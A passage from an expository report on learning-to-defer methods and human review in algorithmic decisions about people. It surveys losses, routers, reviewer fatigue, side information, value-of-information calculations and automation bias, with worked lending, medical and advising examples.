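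In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) trained an image classifier with this kind of loss. The classifier's loss on the training images fell towards zero while the reviewer's stayed the same, so the system learned never to defer. Their method instead treats "defer" as one more possible answer.

1. The designer collects past cases with the recorded facts x, the true outcome y and the reviewer's decision m.
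2. She adds "defer" to the model's possible answers, so a yes-or-no model now has three. The model computes a score for each answer and converts the scores to probabilities q that add up to one.
3. She trains the model to minimise the average of this loss over the past cases, where [m = y] is 1 if the reviewer was right and 0 otherwise:

   loss = −log q(y) − [m = y] × log q(defer)

4. For a new person, the system takes the answer with the highest probability. If that is "defer", the case goes to the reviewer.

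The first term falls as the model puts more probability on the true outcome. The second term applies only when the reviewer was right, and it falls as the model puts more probability on deferring.

To see why this leads to the right rule, consider everyone with the same recorded facts. Let ηₖ be the share who have outcome k, and s the share about whom the reviewer is right. Their average loss is

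−[sum over k of ηₖ × log q(k)] − s × log q(defer)

The weights ηₖ add up to 1, so all the weights together add up to 1 + s. A sum of this form is smallest when each probability is proportional to its weight:

q(k) = ηₖ / (1 + s) and q(defer) = s / (1 + s)

"Defer" therefore has the highest probability exactly when s is greater than the largest ηₖ, that is, when the reviewer is more likely to be right than the model's best answer. Researchers call a loss with this property consistent. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit any pattern.

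This version treats review as free. To include a price, the designer weights each answer's logarithm by how much cheaper that answer is than the most expensive one for the same case. For the three bands, the ideal probabilities are:

| Band | Likelier outcome, free review | "Defer", free review | Likelier outcome, price 0.10 | "Defer", price 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
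| B | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

If review is free, the system defers bands B and C. If review costs 0.10, it defers only band C, as the rule requires.

A simpler approach is to train one model to predict the outcome and another to predict whether the reviewer will be right, then compare their confidence. This also leads to the right rule with enough data, but it may need more data than joint training. Mozannar and Sontag compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10 with 2,000 training images and a simulated reviewer who always recognised five of the ten kinds of object and guessed at the rest. The jointly trained system was right 70.1% of the time, and the separately trained one 62.3%.

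Joint training can also help when the model is too simple to fit everyone, because the model can concentrate on the people whom reviewers judge badly. In 200 simulated populations, a linear model that ignored the outcomes of cases the reviewer got right beat separate training by 6.4 percentage points on average. But such a model may be badly wrong about the people it usually defers, so an agency should not let it decide their cases when reviewers are away.

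### Leaving the existing model untouched

An agency that buys its model from a vendor usually cannot retrain it. Two-stage methods keep the model fixed and train only a router, a second model that assigns each case to the first model or to a human reviewer. The simplest version, which Madras and colleagues also tested, sets two cutoffs on the existing model's probability and sends everyone in between to a reviewer. The cutoffs can reflect a reviewer's average accuracy, but not differences in that accuracy among people with the same probability. To account for those differences, the router must also use the recorded facts about each person.

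Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) treat the fixed model as one of several deciders. The router's loss on a case is the penalty for the decider it picks, such as 1 if that decider is wrong and 0 otherwise. This loss is hard to minimise directly, because a small change in the router's scores usually leaves its choice and the loss unchanged, but occasionally switches the choice. Training therefore minimises a smooth substitute for the loss.

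Training with earlier substitutes found the best router if the designer allowed routers of any form, but if she allowed only a restricted family, it could miss a router in that family that made no mistakes. Mao and colleagues derived substitutes with which training finds the best router in the first case and an error-free router, if one exists, in the second. Their result covers a choice between two deciders, and more than two under additional assumptions. The guarantee for restricted families matters to an agency that wants a router simple enough to explain, such as a short scorecard, but it applies only if some router in the family makes no mistakes, which is unlikely in decisions about people.

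### Few recorded reviewer decisions

All these methods need cases with both a true outcome and a reviewer's decision. Institutions may have many outcomes but few reviewer decisions, especially if the model has been deciding most cases.

Mozannar and Sontag used a helper model to fill in the missing reviewer decisions. They started with CIFAR-10H, which records about fifty people's answers for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and simulated an average person by drawing from those answers. They trained the helper on half of these images to predict when this simulated reviewer was likely to be wrong, then used it to make estimates for 50,000 images without human answers. The helper did not have to predict the reviewer's answer, because the loss depends only on whether that answer is right.

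The resulting system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.1% for separate training and 95.2% for the simulated person alone. It deferred 48% of the images to the person, while the separately trained system deferred 21%, so part of the improvement came from more human work. Still, it was more accurate than the person alone with about half as many human decisions.

A new reviewer may have few recorded decisions. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, trained one model to predict whether each of ten reviewers would be right, given a few examples of that reviewer's past answers. They used its predictions to train the deferral system, which quickly approached the accuracy of one trained on complete records. In the hardest test, each reviewer had labelled only 20 images, two for each of ten categories.

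The simulated reviewers made this task unusually easy. Each was always right about eight categories and always wrong about the other two, so one example from a category showed how the reviewer would do on the rest of that category. If a benefits officer judges 88% of self-employed applicants correctly and 93% of employees, it would take hundreds of recorded decisions to measure the difference.

### Several reviewers with different strengths

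With several reviewers, the rule is to assign each case to the reviewer or model with the lowest expected cost. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of being wrong about a self-employed applicant. A general reviewer has a 25% chance of error and charges 100 dollars, while a specialist has a 12% chance and charges 200. If an error costs 1,000 dollars, the expected costs are 400 for the model, 350 for the general reviewer and 320 for the specialist. For an employee, the specialist might have a 30% chance of error and an expected cost of 500, so the general reviewer would be the better choice.

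The obvious way to extend Mozannar and Sontag's loss to several reviewers is to add a "defer" answer for each reviewer and a term for each one who was right. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows how this distorts training. If nine reviewers were right about a case, its loss has ten terms, and it can influence the model's scores ten times as much as a case they all got wrong. Easy cases therefore dominate training, and the model may learn too little from the people whom all the reviewers misjudge.

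When several reviewers are right about a case, one earlier remedy counts only the highest-scoring of them. Montreuil and colleagues prove that training then lowers the scores of the other correct reviewers. A reviewer's small early lead can become permanent, and a specialist who is right about a rare type of case may never receive such cases.

One solution is to estimate each reviewer's probability of being right separately from the outcome probabilities. Only the outcome probabilities have to add up to one, so two reviewers can both have a probability of 0.9. In simulations, this method kept rare specialists in use. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, it did better than the original loss in all 36 matched comparisons. The method also allows two-stage training.

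A router can choose what information to buy as well as whom to ask. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, add a fee for each source of information and pick the combination of decision-maker and source with the lowest expected cost. In the example, a 30-dollar employment check that cuts the general reviewer's chance of error from 25% to 15% lowers the reviewer's expected cost from 350 to 280 dollars. That is less than the specialist's expected cost without the check.

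### Reviewers who tire or change

A reviewer's error rate can change within a day. Suppose it rises from 25% to 35% in band C during a long shift. The gain from review falls from 0.15 to 0.05, below the 0.10 needed to justify a review, so the model should now decide cases that it would have deferred that morning.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained to take account of how many cases the reviewer has already handled. The designer sets a minimum and a maximum share of cases for review, and a penalty grows during training whenever the share falls outside those limits. The policy also learns that sending a case to the reviewer now makes them less accurate later, so it can save their attention for harder cases.

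The simulated reviewers became more accurate as they warmed up, then less accurate as they tired. In one example curve for a session of 100 cases, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks near 100% after five cases, and is down to about 73% after 60. Across four image datasets, the policy was more accurate than four existing methods at every level of coverage. However, the reviewers' mistakes depended only on how many cases they had seen, not on the difficulty of the case, and they never recovered during a session. The results therefore show how much a policy can gain when reviewers tire roughly as expected.

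Such a policy can also treat two people with identical files differently because one file arrived late in the day. When a decision can wait, an agency could hold a difficult file until the next morning instead of letting the model decide it.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) replaces the reviewer's error rate e with one that depends on time, without assuming a particular fatigue curve. It estimates this rate in two ways. One version learns a separate "defer" score for each position in a session. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next and whose inputs include whether the reviewer's last checked decision was right.

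The researchers simulated a radiologist whose accuracy in reading chest X-rays varied over the week, following a pattern from a study of fatigue. Across 14 medical findings, both versions averaged an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.79 for a system that didn't account for time. But they exaggerated the changes in accuracy to make the methods easier to tell apart, so a hospital should expect a smaller improvement.

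Most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, withholding all feedback about the reviewer's decisions lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points. Feedback mattered more when the reviewer's accuracy dropped unexpectedly. The system gets feedback only on deferred cases, so if it has stopped deferring, it cannot detect that the reviewer's accuracy has recovered.

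Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, describe a system that learns case by case while reviewers come and go. It finds out only whether the decider it chose was right, so it makes some choices at random. Under their assumptions, they prove a limit on how far its total loss can exceed that of the best fixed linear rule. Averaged over T cases, this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/3), so a thousand times as many cases cut it to a tenth.

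Randomness is a serious problem in decisions about people, because the method randomly chooses outcomes as well as reviewers. A benefits agency using the method as published would occasionally grant or deny a claim at random. The agency could instead send extra cases to reviewers at random, but the published proof does not cover that version.

### Deferral without training

*No Need for Learning to Defer* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) replaces the trained router with prediction sets. If a case's set contains one outcome, the model decides. If it contains several, the case goes to the reviewer with the best record of telling those outcomes apart. For a picture whose set is "cat, dog", the method uses only past cases where both the correct label and the reviewer's answer were cat or dog, and picks the reviewer who was right most often. Adding a new reviewer requires some test cases but no retraining.

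They compared this method with several trained methods on CIFAR-10H and on HAM10000, a set of skin images for which they simulated nine reviewers. The table shows results for this method and the strongest trained method on one of their three networks. The last column uses the running example's prices, $1,000 for an error and $100 for a review. Neither method had been tuned for these prices.

| Dataset and method | Accuracy | Share reviewed | Labelled cases per reviewer | Cost per case |
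|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, model alone | 91.7% | 0% | None | 83 dollars |
| CIFAR-10H, prediction sets | 99.2% | 49% | 1,500 | 57 dollars |
| CIFAR-10H, trained deferral | 99.6% | 100% | 50,000 | 104 dollars |
| HAM10000, model alone | 81.2% | 0% | None | 189 dollars |
| HAM10000, prediction sets | 89.6% | 39% | 840 | 143 dollars |
| HAM10000, trained deferral | 89.2% | 15% | 8,000 | 124 dollars |

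On CIFAR-10H, trained deferral was slightly more accurate than the training-free method but sent every image to a reviewer, which at these prices costs more than using the model alone. On skin images, the two methods had similar accuracy, and trained deferral needed far fewer reviews. Bary and colleagues estimate that on CIFAR-10H, the trained method becomes reliably more accurate than theirs only with between 11,400 and 17,700 labelled images per reviewer. Few welfare offices could collect that many, so the training-free method has an advantage where records are scarce.

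The method is less useful for yes-or-no decisions, because any set with more than one outcome contains both, so the method always picks the reviewer with the highest overall accuracy. It also assumes that a reviewer is equally good at all cases with the same true outcome. A reviewer who judges self-employed applicants well and others badly would look average, and the method would have no way to match her with self-employed applicants.

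### Real and simulated reviewers

Many of these results come from simulated reviewers, whose mistakes follow a pattern that the researchers chose and often designed their method to find. A real officer's mistakes may have no simple relation to the recorded facts, which would leave the router with little to learn.

The studies described here that used real human answers took them from CIFAR-10H. Mozannar and Sontag drew from the pooled answers of many people. Bary and colleagues tested their method on the recorded answers but generated the human labels needed to train the competing methods. Montreuil and colleagues tested separate probabilities for outcomes and reviewers on four real datasets, including CIFAR-10H, and found that this approach preserved the quality of the model's own predictions.

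Mou and colleagues checked simulation most directly. They first simulated three CIFAR-10H participants from the way their accuracy changed during a session, then replayed each participant's 200 actual answers in the original order. In the replay, accuracy with the recurrent network was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points higher than with a system that ignored time, though the third gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The simulated gains were similar for these three people, at 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points. Large changes in accuracy were rare, however. In a dataset of 2,571 people, the researchers identified nine who had passed the attention checks and whose accuracy fell by more than ten points between the two halves of a session.

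CIFAR-10H participants named everyday objects in pictures and were right about 95% of the time. Training a deferral system requires a known correct answer for each case, to check whether the reviewer was right. Every CIFAR-10H picture has one, but lenders and courts have none for the people they refuse or detain. A system trained on lenders' or courts' records would learn how often reviewers wrongly approve people, but not how often they wrongly refuse them.

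## Using knowledge that the model does not have

A model gives two people with identical records the same prediction and confidence estimate, however different they are, and a router that uses the same records also treats them alike. Any fact that distinguishes them has to come from outside those records. A reviewer may already know it, or the institution can ask for it before deciding. Side information means relevant facts that are available to a reviewer but not to the model, such as how ill a patient looks or what an applicant explains over the phone.

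### The broken-leg problem

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone sensible would stop relying on it after learning that the professor had just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but people don't need data to see how one would affect his evening.

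Meehl also warned that people too often think they have found an exception like the broken leg. By then, about 20 studies had compared formulas with clinicians' judgment. After a later correction to one study, the formulas were at least as accurate as the clinicians in all of them, even though the clinicians in several studies had extra information.

A reviewer can find many real exceptions and still increase the number of errors. Suppose a formula is right about 90 of 100 people, and a reviewer reverses 20 of its predictions. Six of the reversals correct a mistake and 14 create one. The reviewer has corrected more than half of the formula's errors, but the total has risen from 10 to 18. If all errors are equally serious, reversals help only when more than half of them are right.

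### Groups that no model can tell apart

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, use past cases to find where reviewers' judgment is worth having. They look for groups of people whom no available model can usefully tell apart. If reviewers' judgments correlate with outcomes within such a group, the reviewers add something that the models lack.

Identical records are the simplest case. Suppose that in the admissions example a reviewer who can see work experience recommends ten of the 100 applicants, including nine of the ten who would do well. All 100 have the same major and grades, so she cannot have used those to pick them out.

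Few people in a real dataset have identical records, so Alur and colleagues use a looser condition. Let F be a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. Let f(X) be a model's prediction from the recorded facts X, and let Y be the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1. A group S is α-indistinguishable to the class if, for every model f in F,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

Cov is covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. People in the group may have different records and even different predictions, as long as the differences in predictions are almost unrelated to who does well.

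Designers can find such groups in two main ways. If the class contains only a few models, they can group people who get nearly the same prediction from each model. A group meets the condition if no model's predictions vary by more than 4α within it. This method requires only the models' outputs, so an agency can use it with models it bought from vendors.

If the class is infinite, the designer can use a form of multicalibration. She adjusts one combined predictor until no model in the class could noticeably reduce the error among people who share a prediction. She then treats people with the same prediction as a group.

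### Testing reviewers and using their judgment

To test reviewers in one group, the designer calculates the covariance between their judgments, Ŷ, and the outcomes. For yes-or-no values, this is the share of people with "yes" on both, minus the product of the shares with "yes" on each. In the admissions example, it is 0.09 − 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.08.

Alur and colleagues prove that if some model in a class of yes-or-no models captures everything useful in the reviewers' judgments, the covariance is at most √(α/2). When α is 0.005, this limit is 0.05. When the records are identical, α is zero and so is the limit. If the covariance exceeds the limit by more than chance would explain, no model in the class can replace the reviewers in that group.

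Reviewers could pass the test without side information if they interpret the same facts in a way that the models in the class are too simple to copy. A more flexible model might then do just as well. Passing is stronger evidence of side information when the class includes more flexible models.

The procedure for using reviewers' judgment has three steps.

1. The designer divides past cases into indistinguishable groups.
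2. In each group, she fits a straight line, γ + βŶ, that predicts the outcome from the reviewer's judgment.
3. For a new person, she finds the right group, gets a reviewer's judgment and puts it into that group's formula.

When reviewers' judgments don't predict outcomes, β is zero and the formula gives everyone the group average, so the institution can skip the review. This method uses the reviewer's judgment as one piece of evidence, whereas deferral makes it the decision. Even a reviewer who is much too strict can therefore be useful, if the people she favours do better than the rest. The judgment can also be free text, such as a doctor's notes, if a second model turns the text into a prediction.

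The main theorem gives the minimum gain. Within each group, for every model f in the class,

E[(Y − γ − βŶ)²] + 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ E[(Y − f(X))²] + 2α

where E is the average over people in the group. The formula that uses the reviewer's judgment has a lower squared error than any model in the class, by at least four times the squared covariance, minus an allowance of 2α.

The proof bounds how much fitting the line reduces the squared error compared with predicting the group average. The reduction equals Cov(Y, Ŷ)² divided by the variance of Ŷ. That variance is at most 1/4 because Ŷ lies between 0 and 1, so the reduction is at least 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)². Because the group is indistinguishable, no model in the class can improve on the group average by more than 2α.

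In the admissions example, no model can do better than predicting 0.10 for everyone, which gives a squared error of 0.09. The reviewer's formula predicts 0.90 for the ten applicants she recommends and about 0.01 for the others, which cuts the error to 0.019. The gain of 0.071 is well above the guaranteed minimum of 0.026. However, estimating β requires records of how such applicants turned out.

### Radiologists and eight X-ray models

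Alur and colleagues tested the approach on eight models from the leaderboard of a public competition to classify chest X-rays. The models had trained on 224,316 images. The task was to detect atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung, in 500 test images. The correct answer was the majority view of five radiologists. Three other radiologists did the same task, and on average these three performed about as well as the models.

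The researchers then grouped the images by the eight models' answers. In one group of 148 images (29.6% of the total), every model answered "collapse". A hospital can identify this group in advance because doing so requires only the models' answers. The reported rates imply that 106 of these patients had a collapse and 42 did not.

| Reader | Collapses found, of 106 | Patients correctly cleared, of 42 | Total errors |
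|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight models | 106 | 0 | 42 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 41 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 51 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 41 |

Alur and colleagues conclude that all three radiologists outperformed every model in this group. They measured performance by the correlation between answers and outcomes, which is zero for a model that gives everyone the same answer. But two radiologists made only slightly fewer errors than the models and one made more, so a hospital would gain little by letting a radiologist overrule the models here.

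The radiologists' answers are still useful as evidence. Of the 113 patients in whom the first radiologist saw a collapse, 89 had one, compared with only 17 of the 35 in whom that radiologist saw none. A hospital could use this difference to decide who needs another scan. A system that abstains only when models disagree would never refer these patients to the radiologist, because all eight models agree about them.

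The radiologists saw only the X-rays, as the models did, so they contributed no side information. Alur and colleagues therefore regard the result as a minimum for what doctors could add after meeting the patient. But radiologists also supplied the correct answers, so part of the advantage could reflect shared habits in how radiologists read X-rays. Results were similar for two of the four other conditions tested, and the sample was too small to draw conclusions about the other two.

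A second experiment tests side information more directly. Participants looked at photos of groups who had just attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The models had only 33 features taken from each photo, such as the number of people and whether they were smiling. A predictor built from small decision trees was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best-performing set of participants. Yet within each of the three subsets of photos that the trees could not divide further, the participants' guesses still tracked the results. A model that processed the photos directly might have used some of the same clues.

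### Emergency-room doctors

*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to 3,617 patients who came to emergency rooms with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard risk score from 0 to 23, uses nine recorded facts, including pulse and blood pressure. A patient had a bad outcome if they needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days. Counting returns provided an outcome for discharged patients too.

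| Rule | Patients admitted | Accuracy | Bad outcomes caught | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if the score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors look inaccurate because they admitted nearly everyone who might be in danger. To find out whether the doctors also knew something that the score missed, the researchers first compared patients who matched on all nine facts. Most of the 669 resulting groups had only a handful of patients, too few to identify which patients would benefit from a doctor's judgment. Using small decision trees as the class of models reduced the number of groups to seven.

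Doctors' decisions still correlated with outcomes within these groups, most clearly in one group. In the highest-risk group, doctors admitted everyone, so their decisions added no information. Across all patients, including the doctors' judgment lowered the squared error from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a test sample of 724.

The researchers also considered rules that, for each of seven groups, admit everyone, send everyone home, or leave the decision to the doctor. There are 3⁷ = 2,187 such rules. One left the decision to doctors in a single group and decided the other 86% of cases automatically. It caught 97.4% of bad outcomes, short of the 99% that clinical guidelines expect, and admitted 53.6% of the patients who turned out not to need admission, while doctors admitted 77.0% of them. This isn't much better than admitting everyone with a score above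 2, which requires no doctor.

### How much a reviewer's knowledge is worth

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) measures what reviewers know by its effect on the quality of decisions. It compares the best result an ideal decision-maker could achieve using only the model's inputs with the best result using those inputs and the reviewers' past decisions. If adding the decisions improves the result, the reviewers were using something beyond the inputs. An agency could make this comparison in dollars, using its own costs for wrongful grants and denials.

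Accuracy alone is a poor basis for choosing a reviewer, because a reviewer's knowledge may overlap with the information the model already uses. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses a person who combines her own information with an AI prediction. If she combines them perfectly, the prediction never makes her decisions worse, but it helps less the more the two sources overlap. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who has met the applicant can add more than an equally accurate one who has only read the file.

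A designer often doesn't know what a reviewer knows. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) considers an algorithm that chooses which facts in a file to point out to the reviewer. The choice that is best for a reviewer without side information also gives the best worst-case result across all the side information a reviewer might have. The proof assumes that the reviewer draws the right conclusions from what the algorithm highlights.

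### What college advisers knew

In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) looked for side information in a setting where people act on it. Georgia State University randomly assigned 1,037 new students to its standard advising or to an intensive programme in which software flagged students at risk. After six years, the programme had raised the graduation rate by 7%. The trial ran at eleven institutions, and Georgia State was the only one with significant benefits.

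The trial measured the effect of the whole programme. To study the advisers' own contribution, Schechtman and colleagues used the logs of the five advisers who ran the programme. The logs covered 5,269 meetings and recorded which of 20 kinds of intervention each adviser made, such as correcting a course schedule. The advisers also wrote 1,888 comments.

The researchers paired students with nearly identical records. For each kind of intervention, they randomly swapped the entries within pairs. For example, if an adviser had corrected only one student's schedule, a swap would assign that correction to the other student. If the advisers' choices had no connection with outcomes beyond what the records explained, the swapped data should match the outcomes about as well as the real data. The researchers repeated the swapping many times and counted how often the swapped data matched the outcomes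 at least as well as the real data did.

Five kinds of intervention passed the test, four for a high grade average and one for staying enrolled. They made up 5,615 of the 8,385 interventions analysed, so Schechtman and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of interventions plausibly drew on context outside the algorithm.

That figure is closer to an upper limit than a measurement, because it counts every intervention of any kind that passed the test, including routine ones such as the schedules advisers recommended to most students. The test could also miss rare kinds of intervention.

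Unlike a radiologist, who cannot change a lung by reading a scan, an adviser can change a student's grades by intervening. An intervention that helped every student equally could therefore pass the test even if advisers had no side information. Some students also asked for help with next term's schedule, and they probably intended to stay enrolled anyway. Schechtman and colleagues prove that records, actions and outcomes alone cannot establish that advisers chose the right students for the right reasons.

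The study is also limited by what it counted as the algorithm's information. The researchers had no access to the software's risk scores, and they matched students on facts from the time of enrolment. An adviser who reacted to last term's grades would therefore appear to be using context the algorithm lacked, even though an algorithm could easily use those grades.

The comments provide more direct evidence. One adviser arranged classes close together for a student whose health condition made walking difficult. Another planned courses to inspire a student who was at college mainly because of pressure from their father. Such facts would be hard to turn into columns in a dataset because each applies to so few students. Low engagement, often in the form of missed appointments, would be easier to record. It accounted for 109 of the 166 reasons advisers gave when they told students to book an appointment.

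### Asking for one more fact

Advisers learned many of these facts by talking to students. An institution can do the same in a single case by asking for a document, a test or an interview before it decides. The value of information is the expected loss from deciding now, minus the expected loss from deciding after the answer arrives:

value = lowest expected loss now − sum over answers a of P(a) × lowest expected loss after a

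The institution should ask if the value exceeds the cost of asking, including the delay and the trouble for the person concerned.

An applicant in band C of the running example has a 60% chance of repaying, based on her file. Each error costs 1,000 dollars, so approving her now has an expected loss of 400 dollars. The lender could ask for bank statements at a cost of 40 dollars. In this example, statements show a steady income for 90% of similar applicants who would repay and for 20% of those who would not.

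- **Steady income:** The probability of this answer is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. Her chance of repaying rises to 0.54/0.62, or 87%, and the lender approves her.
- **No steady income:** The probability of this answer is 0.38. Her chance of repaying falls to 0.06/0.38, or 16%, and the lender refuses her.

The lender makes an error if the applicant shows a steady income but would default (8%) or shows no steady income but would repay (6%). The total chance of error is 14%, for an expected loss of 140 dollars. The statements are therefore worth 260 dollars, far more than they cost.

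| Option | Chance of error | Expected loss from errors | Cost of the option | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide now | 40% | 400 dollars | 0 | 400 dollars |
| Reviewer with the same file | 25% | 250 dollars | 100 dollars | 350 dollars |
| Bank statements | 14% | 140 dollars | 40 dollars | 180 dollars |

At these prices, a reviewer who sees only the same file would need an error rate below 8% to be a better choice than the bank statements. A reviewer might achieve this if the file contained a decisive letter that the model did not use. If the decisive fact is absent from the file and the model already makes the best use of the rest, nobody working from that file can get the error rate below 40%, so review would only add 100 dollars to the cost. The test of reviewers within indistinguishable groups can help distinguish these situations, as long as the reviewers saw only what the model was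 given.

An answer that cannot change the decision has no value under this calculation. If an applicant has a 97% chance of repaying, statements that show no steady income would lower that chance to about 80%. The lender would approve the loan either way, so it should not ask for the statements.

But a designer who requests more evidence only when the model's confidence is low can miss useful questions. In the admissions example, the model is confident enough to reject all 100 applicants under Chow's rule with a 10% limit. Suppose the university asks everyone about work experience, and nine of the ten promising applicants report some, along with one of the other 90. Admitting those who report some reduces the number of errors from ten to two. At 1,000 dollars per error, the question saves 80 dollars per applicant, and adding it to a form costs much less.

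The calculation requires knowing how often each answer comes from people with each outcome. An institution can learn this by requesting the evidence from a random sample of applicants and tracking their outcomes. If it asks only people who already look suspicious, its estimates will apply only to them.

Gathering evidence can also burden the person who provides it. Alur and colleagues note that endoscopy, the standard way to find the source of bleeding in the upper digestive tract, is invasive and costly, especially when urgent. Guidelines therefore allow hospitals to send home patients with a score of 0 or 1 and investigate later.

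Some people cannot supply the usual document for reasons unrelated to the decision. Suppose only half of the applicants who earn cash and would repay can show a steady income on a bank statement, instead of 90%. An applicant who earns cash and cannot show one still has a 48% chance of repaying, so refusing her would be wrong almost half the time. The statements are then worth only 20 dollars, half of what they cost. It may be better to ask her for an interview or a letter from a regular customer.

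## Organising human review so that exceptions are recognised

Suppose the applicant who earns cash sends a letter from a regular customer, and her file goes to a reviewer. The letter helps her only if the reviewer reads it, gives it the right weight and can approve the loan against the model's recommendation. Institutions often assume that these conditions hold. According to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin both accepted risk scores in sentencing because judges keep discretion over how to use them. Whether that discretion helps anyone depends on what reviewers see, what they know about the case, and how much time and authority they have.

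### What the reviewer sees

The Minneapolis Fed's *Who Decides?*, an article about bail decisions, sets out four arrangements. In the first three, people decide with no algorithmic information, with a prediction, or with both a prediction and a recommendation. In the fourth, a rule built on the algorithm dictates the outcome.

Adding a recommendation to a prediction can change how a reviewer behaves even if it adds no new information. If "refuse" is added to "40% chance of default", for example, she needs a reason to approve the loan. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* presents a mathematical model of this effect, in which departing from a recommendation in itself makes the reviewer worse off. A judge may hesitate to overrule a high-risk assessment, and a doctor may fear the consequences of departing from a recommended procedure, so either could follow a recommendation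 they believe is wrong. A designer who wants reviewers to act on exceptions therefore has some reason to show a probability without a recommended action.

When the model is uncertain, the designer can withhold the prediction, show it with a warning, or show it only after the reviewer has recorded a first judgment. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, compare withholding with warning. In both designs, the system intervenes when the entropy of the prediction reaches a cutoff. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, entropy is

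H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and 1 when p is one half. A cutoff of 0.8 includes every probability between about 0.24 and 0.76. In the running example, entropy is about 0.97 for band C, 0.61 for band B and 0.19 for band A, so only band C would trigger an intervention.

Withholding a weak prediction stops the reviewer from copying it, but also discards any information it contains. Suppose a reviewer in band C thinks an applicant is 75% likely to repay, which is odds of 3 to 1, and the model predicts default with 60% confidence, or 1.5 to 1. If the reviewer's information is independent of the model's and the two outcomes are equally common in the band, the combined odds of repayment are 3/1.5, or 2 to 1, and she should still approve. If she is only 55% sure, her odds are 1.22 to 1. The combined odds are then 0.81 to 1, a 45% chance of repayment,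 so she should change her mind, but she would not know to do so if the prediction were withheld.

Sargeant and colleagues propose marking uncertain predictions with a yellow flag, and they consider how a lender might respond to it. If the model predicts default and the lender refuses the loan, she may have checked the file or simply accepted the prediction. If she approves the loan, she may have used a fact that the model lacked, which is the override an exception needs. They worry most about the lender who refuses an applicant after the model has predicted repayment. She may have relevant information, or she may be counting the flag itself against the applicant.

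Sargeant and colleagues prefer the warning on legal grounds, but they did not test either design on reviewers and leave open whether flags improve decisions. They also ask for studies of whether flags change override rates more for some demographic groups than for others. They assume that the uncertainty estimates are well calibrated and that reviewers are trained to interpret the flag. How often the flag appears also matters, because people stop noticing frequent warnings. In the running example, lowering the cutoff from 0.8 to 0.6 would add band B and raise the share of flagged files from 10% to 30%.

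A flag should include the reason the case was sent for review, because different reasons call for different work. Ana's outcome is close to a coin toss on the recorded facts, so the reviewer should look for a new fact. For Ben, she should know that equally good models give opposite answers. For the 85-year-old borrower, she should know that the score is based on almost no similar cases. If a document is missing, she needs to know which one so that she can ask for a substitute.

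The third design, recording a first judgment before the prediction appears, takes longer but keeps the prediction from influencing the reviewer's first reading of the file. It also produces better data for training a deferral system or testing for side information, because decisions that reviewers make after seeing the model's answer partly reflect that answer. None of the field studies discussed below compares these three designs, so a designer choosing among them would have to run a trial.

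### When reviewers follow the model too closely

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's recommendation despite available information that contradicts it. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe two forms. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, as when a doctor orders an invasive test despite other results that make the test inadvisable. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Flagging only some files could encourage omission errors, because reviewers may assume that unflagged files need no attention.

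The running example shows how many errors automation bias can add. In band C, the model makes 400 errors in 1,000 cases and reviewers working alone make 250. If reviewers see the model's prediction and adopt it in a random share f of the cases where they disagree with it, they make 250 + 150 × f errors.

| Share of disagreements in which reviewers give in | Errors in band C | Cost of errors and reviews |
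|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 350,000 dollars |
| One third | 300 | 400,000 dollars |
| One half | 325 | 425,000 dollars |
| All | 400 | 500,000 dollars |

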